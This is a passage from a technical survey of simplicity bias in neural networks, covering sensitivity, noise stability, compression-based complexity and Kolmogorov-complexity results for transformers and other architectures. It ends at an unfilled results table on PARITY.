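For text, *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) replaces words instead. Most random replacements produce nonsense, so a language model suggests words that fit the rest of the sentence. The sensitivity at a word is the variance of the label across these suggestions, with labels scaled from −1 to +1.

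In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", every suggested replacement for "gorgeous" left the review positive, so the sensitivity there is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the suggested replacements for "funny" included both "bleak" and "honest", and the sensitivity is 0.58.

Sometimes only a change to a whole phrase reverses the label. Block sensitivity accounts for this by dividing the sentence into separate groups of words and adding up the variances of the groups, using the division that gives the largest total. The block sensitivity is 0.93 for the first review and 1.88 for the second. These figures are lower bounds because searching all groups would take too long.

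Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks, using RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, to label the altered sentences. Sorting reviews into positive and negative had low sensitivity. Three tasks designed to require reasoning had the highest. One of them, RTE, involves deciding whether a passage implies a statement. For a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple and the statement that he worked there, they found five separate groups of words where changing any one group could reverse the answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a more extreme case, a graph-search task in which changing one token of the question changes the whole answer.

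On more sensitive tasks, simple models improved less over always guessing the most common label. The correlation between sensitivity and improvement was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors, −0.82 for LSTMs without pretraining, and close to zero for RoBERTa. The averaging model fails partly because it can't represent sensitive functions. Its block sensitivity has an upper limit that doesn't depend on text length. LSTMs have no such limit, so their failures must come from learning.

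RoBERTa's errors could have inflated these estimates, so Hahn and colleagues also had people label altered sentences from RTE and from a film-review task. The human labels gave similar estimates, and RTE remained the more sensitive task. The researchers conjecture that pretraining teaches a model sensitive operations that are useful for many tasks, so that learning a new task only requires adding an insensitive classifier.

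Their experiment on bit strings is harder to interpret. LSTMs quickly fitted random functions of low sensitivity, but after 100,000 training steps they still did hardly better than chance on highly sensitive ones. Yet LSTMs learn PARITY easily, so high sensitivity alone can't be the obstacle. The random functions also differed in description length; with 15 bits, the least sensitive ones had at most 121 coefficients, while those of medium sensitivity had up to 17,875.

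### Adding noise to images and word vectors

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity by adding random noise to one image patch or one word vector at a time and counting how often the network's prediction changed. Within each image dataset, they compared networks with similar accuracy.

| Dataset | Transformers | Other architectures |
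|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.083 (ResNet-18 and ConvMixer), 0.367 (DenseNet-121) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.010 | 0.045 to 0.056 |
| ImageNet (large photos, pretrained networks) | 0.019 | 0.034 (ConvNeXt) |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

Dividing images into patches does not seem to explain vision transformers' low sensitivity scores, because ConvMixer also uses patches and was as sensitive as an ordinary convolutional network.

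The results on text differ from those of Bhattamishra and colleagues, who found no such gap between transformers and LSTMs when they replaced whole words in reviews. The two studies used different datasets and changed the input in different ways. Vasudeva and colleagues chose noise to stay close to the original word, but the noise in their main text experiments had a standard deviation almost four times that of the normalized word vector's entries, which is not a small change. They report similar results with about half as much noise.

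They also tried to separate low sensitivity from dependence on few inputs. In artificial sentences, a one-layer attention model could infer the label either from one reliable token or from the majority among many common tokens. In the first dataset, each sentence had three copies of the reliable token and a majority of 3 to 2, so replacing one token could overturn the majority but couldn't remove all three copies. The second dataset had one copy of the reliable token and a majority of 12 to 5.

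The model relied on the less sensitive feature in both datasets, which was the reliable token in the first and the majority in the second. But that feature was also the stronger signal each time. The first dataset had three copies of the reliable token and a majority lead of one vote, while the second had one copy and a lead of seven votes. Gradient descent may just have learned the stronger signal first.

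### Robustness and flat minima

Low sensitivity makes a function robust to errors in its input. If each bit of a random string flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. MAJORITY on 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, so flipping each bit with probability 1 percent changes the output at most about 8 percent of the time.

Vasudeva and colleagues tested transformers and convolutional networks on real images with 14 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and simulated weather. The transformers were more accurate on almost all of them. Because the architectures differ in many ways, this comparison alone can't show that low sensitivity was the reason. The researchers therefore trained the same transformer with a penalty for changing its output when one patch was noisy. Its sensitivity fell and its accuracy on corrupted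 images rose, mostly for noise and blur.

The penalty also led to a flatter minimum. When the researchers randomly changed the weights, 40 percent of predictions changed, compared with 53 percent without the penalty. The average change in output fell from 39 to 9, but that could partly reflect smaller outputs. The result fits Hahn and Rofin's theorem that highly sensitive functions have sharp minima, although it comes from one architecture and one dataset.

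### Disturbing every input at once

Average sensitivity measures the effect of one change at a time. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* that this measure doesn't extend naturally to real-valued inputs and doesn't explain why language models depend mainly on a few tokens. In texts of 256 tokens, they found that 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence on the output, so together these tokens had at least half of it.

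They propose noise stability instead. Let X be a random input and Y a noisy copy in which every bit has correlation ρ with the original. The noise stability of f is the average of f(X) · f(Y), which equals

Σ ρ^|S| · c(S)²

For real-valued inputs, a different set of polynomials replaces the products of bits.

Two functions can have the same average sensitivity but different noise stability. Suppose one has all its weight on products of two bits, while another has 90 percent on single bits and 10 percent on products of 11 bits. Both have an average sensitivity of 2. At ρ = 0.5, the first has a noise stability of 0.25 and the second 0.45, because a small weight on large products raises average sensitivity a lot but hardly affects noise stability.

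Noise stability also gives tighter limits on the weight of products of many inputs. If noise stability is at least 1 − δ times the total weight, products of T or more inputs hold at most a fraction δ/(1 − ρ^T) of that weight. For four language models, Haris and colleagues obtained limits 2 to 10 times lower than those from average sensitivity.

But noise stability doesn't explain the dependence on a few tokens either. FIRST depends on a single bit and (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n depends equally on all n bits, yet they have the same noise stability and the same average sensitivity, because both have all their weight on single bits.

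Adding a reward for noise stability to the training objective made training faster. A transformer learned modular addition in about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, and the speed-up was similar for parities of two or three hidden bits with noisy labels. On real text, a model reached 70 percent next-token accuracy after 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. That model was tiny, with a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

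### When the wrong function fits noisy inputs best

Insensitive functions are robust to noise at test time, but noise in the training inputs can lead a learner to a function that is too insensitive. Take the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and suppose each bit flips with probability 0.3 before the learner sees it. When the learner sees 11, the original string was also 11 with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so even then the correct label is slightly more likely to be 0. The best rule for noisy strings is therefore to always answer 0.

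| Rule | Average sensitivity | Errors on noisy strings | Errors on clean strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two bits | 1 | 25.5% | 0% |
| Always 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |

Adding noisy examples doesn't help, because the wrong rule fits them slightly better than the true one. For the AND of k bits, always answering 0 becomes the best rule once (1 − p)^k falls below one half, where p is the chance that each input bit is flipped. That threshold is about 29 percent for two bits, 16 percent for four and 8 percent for eight.

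Peters and colleagues calculated how much noise lowers the sensitivity of the best rule when the target is a random function of n bits, for large n. The target has an average sensitivity of about n/2. The best rule for noisy strings has about 0.43n when 10 percent of the bits flip, 0.34n at 20 percent and 0.24n at 30 percent. Among several million random functions of 5 to 8 bits, they found none for which the best rule for noisy strings was more sensitive than the target, though they constructed an exception.

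As described earlier, transformers settled on a less sensitive function even when the target fitted the noisy data almost as well. In that experiment, Peters and colleagues used 14-bit strings in which eight bits mattered, with a flip rate of 20 percent. The target is 1 if exactly three or four of those eight bits are 1. The best rule for noisy strings also returns 1 when exactly two of them are 1.

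The best rule has an average sensitivity of 2.625, against 3.5 for the target. It is right on 62.4 percent of noisy strings, while the target is right on 62.0 percent. On the researchers' 10,000 training examples, the rule's expected lead is about 39 examples, hardly more than the typical random variation of 33. The training data therefore barely distinguish the two functions and do little to explain the transformers' choice.

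Rewarding sensitivity during training let transformers learn this target, but it didn't help when the wrong rule had a larger advantage. One example is the majority of four bits, with ties counted as 1, at a flip rate of 32 percent. The most accurate rule on noisy strings is then the OR of the four bits, which beats the target by about 2.2 percentage points but is wrong on a quarter of clean strings. Transformers usually failed to learn the majority target and did no better than LSTMs.

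Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in text could similarly make it harder for language models to learn arithmetic, but they tested only bit strings with independent flips. For their random juntas, the best rule for the noisy data was usually the target itself when fewer than about 10 percent of the bits flipped, so the problem may be rare in cleaner data.

### Larger parities

Parities don't have this problem, because the parity is still the best rule for noisy strings. Flipping input bits has the same effect as flipping labels. If each of four relevant bits flips with probability 0.1, the label disagrees with the parity of the noisy string about 30 percent of the time.

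*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on parities of half the input bits, with some labels flipped. The transformers learned better from the noisy labels, while the fully connected networks often memorized the errors. This agrees with Peters and colleagues' findings on parities and with the earlier results on label noise.

The transformers did worse than the fully connected networks on large parities, even with correct labels. Within 10,000 training steps, both kinds of network learned parities on 16-bit inputs from 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected networks learned parities on 22-bit inputs, but the transformers couldn't fit the training data for 18-bit inputs. When every training step used new examples, the transformers failed at all input lengths above 10 bits.

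Much of this was due to too little training time. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples, transformers learned parities on 20-bit inputs from 240,000 examples. But at 22 bits, they fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000, even with ten times as many steps.

Paren attributes both the tolerance of noise and the trouble with large parities to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The experiments don't rule out other explanations. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks, and they were trained with dropout and weight decay, which discourage memorization. Longer inputs made the target more sensitive, but they also made the search harder, because there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16 and 705,432 ways to choose 11 out of 22.

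In another experiment, the input contained one parity that always matched the label and five smaller ones that each matched it 60 percent of the time. The transformers failed to learn the reliable parity when it was large. Noisy labels did not cause this failure, since the reliable parity predicted every label correctly.

### Real data that need more complex functions

The clearest evidence of harm on real data concerns a broader preference for smooth, slowly varying functions. *Neural Redshift* showed that this preference depends strongly on the activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore used an algorithm to choose the activation function for each dataset.

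They described the activation function by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out data. Each round started with new random weights, so that the final function would also work in new networks. To measure complexity, they added up how much a network's output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

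For image classification, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. The usual preference for simplicity therefore suits this task well.

The result was different when networks had to output the class of the same images as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Networks with learned curves were clearly more accurate than ReLU networks, and their functions were more complex. This task is somewhat artificial for photos of objects, because their classes are numbered arbitrarily.

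Tabular data is a more practical test, because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. On 16 real datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data with sharp cutoffs. Learned activation functions closed this gap, and adding a separate learned function for each column worked best. The most accurate networks had low complexity on some datasets and high complexity on others, so making networks more complex wouldn't help on every dataset.

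A preference for simplicity can also make a network ignore useful information. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photo, where both parts predicted the label. ReLU networks used only the digits, and their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photo was informative. Similarly, *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt) found that simple networks trained on images first used correlations between pairs of pixels and only later used the information that encodes edges.

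A suitable activation function made the networks rely more on the photos, but the researchers had to choose it using held-out data in which only the photos were informative. After enough further training, the networks again relied mainly on the digits.

The gains were largest on artificial arithmetic tasks. Networks with a learned activation function learned addition with remainders about ten times faster than ReLU networks. A single activation function learned for 22 such tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 percent.

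All these experiments used small fully connected networks, so they don't show whether transformers would benefit in the same way. Complexity also doesn't explain every improvement, because on photos of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even when their functions were equally complex.

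## What is the evidence that networks favour short descriptions?

Most of the studies so far measured simplicity by how much a function's output changes when its input changes. Ard Louis and colleagues at Oxford compress the function's truth table instead, and they conclude that networks favour functions with short descriptions. Their most detailed evidence comes from fully connected networks with at most seven input bits.

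### A limit on how common a complex function can be

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis start from a general result about feeding random inputs to a simple procedure. Here the random inputs are the network's weights, and P(f) is the chance that the resulting network computes f. The simplicity bound is

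P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The bound works because common functions are easy to specify. If a thousandth of all weight settings give the same function, an efficient code can assign that function a codeword of about ten bits. A description of the network plus those ten bits then specifies the function, so the function can't be very complex. The bound is useful only if the network's description is much shorter than those of the functions it computes and many weight settings give the same function.

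The bound implies only that if networks favour some functions, those functions must be simple. To test whether they do, Valle-Pérez and colleagues randomly drew up to 10 billion weight settings for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. If all 2^128 possible functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, some appeared repeatedly, and the r-th most common had a probability close to 1/(89r). All the common functions compressed well.

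### Cutting a truth table into pieces

The compression measure is a version of an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It reads the truth table from left to right and repeatedly cuts off the shortest piece that hasn't occurred before. For three input bits, in the order 000, 001, 010 and so on, the tables of FIRST and PARITY are 00001111 and 01101001. The algorithm cuts them like this:

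FIRST: 0 | 0001 | 111

PARITY: 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1

The last piece can be a repeat, because the table ends there. A piece may also copy from text that it overlaps, so a long run of equal outputs takes only one piece.

As Mingard and colleagues explain, the score is the number of pieces, averaged over reading the table forwards and backwards, times the base-2 logarithm of the table's length. A constant function scores just the logarithm. FIRST scores 9 and PARITY scores 15, but either table can be written out in eight bits, so at this size the score can rank functions but isn't a realistic description length.

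With seven input bits, a constant function scores 7, FIRST scores 21 and PARITY, which splits into 13 pieces, scores 91. The highest score among 100 million random tables was about 179. From three to seven bits, each additional bit doubles the length of PARITY's table but adds only two pieces. Lempel-Ziv compression therefore detects PARITY's regularity, but it can't detect the regularity of a pseudorandom function. The score also depends on the order of the inputs. The function that copies the second of seven bits scores 28, although it is FIRST with the positions renamed.

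### Changing the strength of the preference

A network that favours simple functions might generalize well for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; 2025 version) by changing the strength of the preference while keeping the architecture fixed. Their network had seven input bits and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. They drew 100 million sets of normally distributed weights for each of several standard deviations between 1 and 8. Larger weights made complex functions more common. With ReLU units, the size of the weights hardly mattered.

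When trained on half of the truth table, networks that started with small weights did much better on simple targets than those with large ones. For a given target, the function the small-weight networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. The large-weight networks typically learned functions more complex than the target.

Even with the largest weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this preference isn't strong enough to offset the growing number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The networks with small weights came close to this. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a single function of complexity 100 is still far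 less likely than one of complexity 20, but the functions of complexity 100 are together 2^8 = 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

The distribution of complexity in random networks also predicted the complexity of trained ones. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each complexity level by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for several targets and training set sizes. In this setting, the preference for simplicity in random networks accounts for most of the preference in trained ones.

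### Networks that return mostly one answer

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that at least part of the preference for short descriptions exists, which the simplicity bound can't establish. They studied the simplest network, a perceptron without a threshold. It multiplies each of its n input bits (0 or 1) by a weight and returns 1 if the sum is positive. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of inputs on which it returns 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

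The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. With two bits and weights of size 1 and 2, the four choices of signs give

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| −1, 2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| 1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |

The same happens for any n: each choice of signs gives a different count, and all choices are equally likely.

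About 10 percent of random perceptrons with seven input bits return 1 on at most 12 of the 128 possible inputs. For a random function, the chance is less than one in 10^22. Few functions have such uneven outputs, so each gets a relatively large share of the probability on average. The paper also proves that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias in very wide networks.

Even among perceptrons that return 1 on exactly half of the inputs, functions with regular truth tables such as 010101… are more common than others, so uneven outputs aren't the whole explanation. But 010101… is the table of the function that copies the last input bit, which also has the lowest degree and average sensitivity possible for a function with balanced outputs. This example therefore can't show whether perceptrons favour short descriptions or low degree and sensitivity.

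### Choosing features by total description length

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* takes the idea of short descriptions beyond Boolean functions. In it, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare trained networks with an ideal learner that compresses the training labels in two parts. The first part describes a rule, and the second corrects the rule's predictions. Leaving out the bits that no rule could save, the total is

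L + N · D

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits per label.

Only the second part grows with N, so the best rule changes as data accumulate. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and a rule based on shape takes 2,100, but the shape rule saves 0.2 bits per label. The colour rule then gives the shorter total below 10,000 examples, and the shape rule does above that.

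To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable cue than its shape. Every image also had a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which could be very informative, but only to a network that had memorized the patterns. The theory predicts that, with more data, a network will switch from relying on colour to relying on shape, and eventually to relying on watermarks, which no longer help when the source of the images changes. The networks switched cues in the same order as the ideal compressor.

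This is good evidence that networks trade complexity against accuracy, but it doesn't show that this complexity is program length. The study estimates L by prequential coding, in which a learner predicts each label from the examples before it, so a rule that takes many examples to learn takes many bits to encode. Marty and colleagues note that L depends on the learning algorithm, since a learner can have prior knowledge built in. PARITY would be simple by such a measure for an LSTM and complex for a transformer, although its shortest program is the same for both.

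### What the correlations leave open

For complex functions, the simplicity bound follows partly from counting. There are about 2^84,700 functions of 20 bits that are constant except on a random 1 percent of inputs. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so a typical one can't have a probability above about 2^(−84,700), whatever the learner's bias. Capturing this is an advantage of description length over average sensitivity, which misses it completely. But neither counting nor an upper bound on probability implies that any simple function is common.

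At seven bits, sampling can't show whether PARITY is rarer than its compression score suggests. The 2019 paper roughly estimates *a* as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can compute, divided by the highest complexity, which gives 128/179, or about 0.72. The bound for PARITY is then about 2^(−60), or 10^(−18), times the bound for a constant function. Even if PARITY were as common as its bound allows, 10 billion draws would almost certainly miss it.

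Several measures of simplicity are correlated among the functions that appear in samples. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for it and with two measures related to sensitivity. They take this as a sign that the result doesn't depend on using Lempel-Ziv compression. The correlations also mean that we can't tell from the samples which of these properties the networks favour.

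The experiment with larger weights also changes compressibility and sensitivity together. Large weights make a deep tanh network chaotic, meaning that even similar inputs produce unrelated internal values. Mingard and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips. The truth table is then incompressible, and the function's average sensitivity is about n/2. The experiment shows that weakening the preference for simple functions harms generalization on simple targets, but it doesn't separate the effect of compressibility from that of sensitivity.

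For larger networks, the evidence is about sensitivity rather than compression. On photos and handwritten digits, both groups of experiments measured sensitivity with the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input close by. This ratio correlated well with probability in random convolutional networks and rose with the size of the weights in fully connected ones.

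### PARITY and other regular tables

Functions that are highly sensitive but compress well can help distinguish a bias towards low sensitivity from a bias towards short descriptions. Mingard and colleagues tested several functions of five bits, training networks on 16 of the 32 inputs. The table shows three of these functions, with scores calculated from the Lempel-Ziv formula.

| Function of five bits | Lempel-Ziv score | Degree | Average sensitivity | Results of the small-weight networks |
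|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the fourth bit | 20 | 1 | 1 | Learned |
| Do the last two bits agree? | 20 | 2 | 2 | Less good on new inputs |
| PARITY | 45 | 5 | 5 | Worse than guessing |

The first two functions have the same compression score, so Lempel-Ziv complexity can't explain why the networks did better on the first. Degree and average sensitivity both rank the three functions in the right order. The second function never appeared in 100 million random networks. Sampling functions uniformly would probably have missed it too, so this shows only that its probability is far below what its compression score would allow.

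Mingard and colleagues call such cases low-complexity, low-probability functions. They explain that these functions come from unusually regular inputs, which in a network means unusually regular weights. Most random weights lack this regularity, so the functions have a small total probability. This is compatible with the bound, but it means that a function with a short program doesn't necessarily have a large share of the weights.

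The result was different in a seven-bit experiment with more training data. The networks were trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and generalized well on both PARITY and the seven-bit version of the two-bit function. The researchers suggest that the large training set was part of the reason.

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a network simple enough for exact calculations, which *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) describes in detail. The first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so each hidden unit checks whether certain bits are 1 and certain others are 0. The network returns 1 if any check succeeds, and a random sign can reverse all its outputs. Such a network is a logical formula, an OR of ANDs, and a function's complexity is the number of bits mentioned in its shortest formula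 of this kind.

PARITY is the most complex function by this measure. Every flip changes its output, so no check can leave out a bit. With four bits, it takes eight checks of four bits each. The smallest network of this kind that can compute every four-bit function has eight hidden units, so each unit would have to perform a different one of these checks. Since each unit has 3^4 = 81 possible settings, the probability is

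8!/81^8 ≈ 2 × 10^(−11)

A uniform choice among the 65,536 functions of four bits would pick PARITY about 700,000 times as often as this network does. The network is therefore strongly biased against PARITY, even though a short program can compute it. Formula length doesn't fully predict the probabilities either, because parities of k bits are rarer than some other functions with formulas of the same length.

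Mingard also trained the network on parities of one to seven of its seven input bits, using a random search that approximates guess and check. The network eventually learned parities of up to four bits. Its accuracy on new inputs never rose above chance for parities of six or seven bits, and it fell for the full seven-bit parity as the training set grew. A likely reason is that all the neighbours of an unseen input have the opposite label, so a preference for insensitive functions favours the wrong answer more strongly as more of those neighbours appear in the training data. A penalty on nonzero weights helped with the smaller parities, and with this penalty the network found the shortest formula for a parity of four bits.

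Other test functions had truth tables that repeated a random pattern of 5 or 13 entries. These tables compress well, but the functions need long formulas because the repeats don't line up with the values of individual bits. Mingard uses them to argue that formula length is a better measure than Lempel-Ziv complexity for this network. The thesis's literature review also attributes ordinary networks' difficulty with PARITY to very wide networks' preference for products of few bits, rather than to program length.

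### Copying and palindromes

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 paper, accepts that common functions are simple but doesn't claim the converse, that all functions with short programs are common. One of his counterexamples is copying a binary number from input to output. A very short program can do this, but Skalse argues that a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers won't reliably copy even ones, and that a network trained on numbers in a certain range won't reliably copy numbers outside it.

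The min-degree rule predicts the first of these failures. Each output bit is a copy of one input bit, so it has degree 1. But the training numbers are all odd, so their last bit is always 1, and the lowest-degree function that fits them outputs a constant 1 for that bit. This function is wrong on every even number. A learner that preferred short programs would copy the last bit like all the others, because an exception would make the program longer. Skalse argues for this failure without reporting measurements, and fully connected networks follow the min-degree rule only loosely. If the failure does occur as described, it is evidence that networks favour low degree over short programs.

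His other example is recognizing palindromes, strings that read the same backwards. A short program can do this too, but the example doesn't support average sensitivity as the better measure. With 20 bits, only 1,024 of about a million strings are palindromes, so the average sensitivity is about 0.04. Always answering no is right on 99.9 percent of random strings, and a network has to do better than that to have learned anything. Degree and maximum sensitivity are both 20, so they do predict difficulty.

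In both examples, the program applies one instruction to every position. A fully connected network cannot reuse an instruction, so it has to learn each position, or each pair of positions, separately. In the discussion of Skalse's examples, one commenter made the more general point that a feed-forward network may fail to find programs that repeat the same procedure many times, even if it is large enough to contain them. Another commenter agreed, and said that such functions need a large circuit despite their low Kolmogorov complexity.

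Another argument in that discussion was that functions that are simple by most other measures have short descriptions, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, smooth functions have short descriptions, but some functions with short descriptions aren't smooth. On this view, networks would favour one particular kind of function with a short description. The argument holds for functions of low degree with ±1 outputs, which do have short descriptions. It fails for average sensitivity, because the functions with random exceptions have low average sensitivity but no short description.

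Skalse also suggests that much research on new architectures amounts to letting networks "see" more kinds of functions, citing units designed for arithmetic. Looped transformers fit this description because they can reuse one instruction at every step.

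## How far can a network's preferences match the universal prior?

Random networks tend to compute functions whose truth tables compress well, but some tables have short programs that standard compressors fail to find. The universal prior includes every program that fits the data, however long it runs and however hard it is to find. A trained network can perform only a limited amount of computation, and it learns only functions that its training procedure can find.

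### Running time and search

Suppose a fixed rule scrambles a 256-bit input a trillion times, and the label is the first bit of the result. A program that computes this label is barely longer than one that scrambles the input only once, so the universal prior gives the two functions similar weights. But a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps in one forward pass (one run from input to output). Unless the trillion steps have a shortcut, no network of practical size can compute the first function in one forward pass.

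One way to narrow this gap is to restrict the prior. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, limit it to programs of at most L bits that halt within T steps. Raising either limit can only add programs. The other way is to let the network run for longer. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites proofs that looping a transformer's layers or giving it a scratchpad makes it Turing-complete, so it can run any program given enough time and memory.

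Training may not find a short program even when the network could run it. Consider a pseudorandom function whose program and secret key total 5,000 bits. A learner that always predicts the label with more total weight under the universal prior makes at most about 5,000 mistakes on this function, however many inputs it sees. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, but the function's own weight of about 2^(−5,000) always remains.

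No fast learner can match the universal prior on a pseudorandom function. If gradient descent predicted new labels better than chance, it would distinguish the function from a random one, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. A large enough network can compute the function with the key built into its weights, but training on examples doesn't lead to those weights.

### The smallest weights that compute a function

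Musat proved that in one class of networks, the smallest weights that compute a function reflect the length of its shortest program.

The networks are looped transformers that apply one block of layers repeatedly. The context grows by one position with each loop, so memory has no fixed limit. Each weight is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ and lies between −M and M, but the network can have any number of weights. For any fixed p ≥ 1, let

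N = Σ |w/δ|^p

where the sum runs over all the weights w. With p = 2, this is the squared norm that weight decay usually penalizes, measured in units of δ². The theorem concerns functions that take strings of any length and always return an answer. If N(f) is the smallest N of any network that computes f, and K(f) is the length of its shortest program, then

N(f) ÷ [K(f)/log₂ K(f)] → 1 as K(f) → ∞

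The fixed step matters because a weight with unlimited digits could store a whole program. With a fixed step, a weight's value holds only a few bits. Its position in the network can hold more, which accounts for the logarithm.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so there are at most N of them. After deleting units that have no nonzero incoming weights, at most about N units remain, and log₂ N bits are enough to specify which unit a weight comes from. The other details take a number of bits proportional to N. A fixed program can then simulate the network from this list, so

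K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + O(N)

The other half turns a program of n bits into a network. Musat takes a table of weights with about n/(log₂ n)² rows and columns, sets about n/log₂ n of the entries to δ, and sets the rest to zero. There are at least 2^n ways to place the nonzero entries, so each program can have its own table. Additional weights read the table one entry at a time, and a fixed set of weights simulates a universal Turing machine that runs the program. The additional weights become negligible as n grows.

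The construction approaches its limit of n/log₂ n nonzero entries very slowly. For a program of n bits, the exact number is n/(log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n), which makes sense only when n is greater than 65,536. A program of a million bits needs about 375,000 entries, whereas n/log₂ n is about 50,000. The two numbers come within a factor of two only at about 13 trillion bits. A larger table would need fewer nonzero entries at ordinary lengths, but the theorem is still about very long programs. PARITY, MAJORITY and FIRST each have one short program for all input lengths, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them needs the smallest weights.

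Even for long programs, the theorem fixes only the ratio between norm and program length, while odds under the universal prior depend on the difference between program lengths. If two functions have shortest programs of 1,000,000 and 1,010,000 bits, the odds in favor of the first are about 2^10,000 to 1. But the lengths differ by only 1 percent, so the limiting ratio doesn't guarantee that the first function also has the smaller norm.

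Musat also applies the theorem to training with weight decay. Let C be the smallest possible value, over all functions f, of K(f) plus the number of bits needed to correct f's predictions on the training data. If the penalty is about log₂ C bits per unit of N, the network with the lowest penalized error has a total whose ratio to C tends to 1 as the tasks become more complex.

This result, like the theorem, concerns the smallest-norm network, not the one that training finds. No algorithm can find the smallest-norm network for every string, because its norm would give a computable lower bound on K that grows without limit. The argument that K is uncomputable rules out such a bound.

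Random weights don't obviously lead to the universal prior either. Musat considers larger and larger looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays bounded, almost none of the networks ever produce output. If that number grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. Musat leaves open whether randomly weighted networks might still be biased toward short programs in some other way.

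No prior can divide a function's probability by a fixed factor for each extra unit of the norm N, because there are roughly 2^(N log₂ N) functions with norm N. That number grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the probabilities can't add up to 1.

Networks without loops need a different measure of complexity. Musat cites a 2025 theorem by Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm of a residual network to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function. A circuit can't reuse its gates, so a program that runs longer generally needs a larger circuit. Circuit size therefore reflects running time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores.

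### Training a transformer to have a short description

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) made description length the training objective. Like Marty and colleagues, they add the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to correct its predictions. The number of bits needed to describe a network depends on a prior over its weights, since a setting with prior probability P takes −log₂ P bits.

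With suitable priors, the smallest total description length for a transformer is provably at most a constant above the best that any program can achieve within given limits on running time and memory, whatever the data. The transformer's number of layers grows in proportion to the time limit, and its context grows in proportion to the memory limit. As both limits increase, the guarantee approaches the one for Kolmogorov complexity. This is stronger than showing that the ratio of the two totals approaches 1, because the same constant bounds the excess however large the totals become.

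In the proof, learned vectors placed before the input store the program, and the rest of the transformer acts as an interpreter. Shaw and colleagues also constructed a version that gradient descent can optimize. Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians with adjustable means and widths, so a network has a short description if its weights cluster tightly around a few values. All layers share the same weights so that extra layers don't lengthen the description.

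They tested this version on PARITY, starting some transformers from random weights and another from weights they had built by hand with the help of a compiler.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
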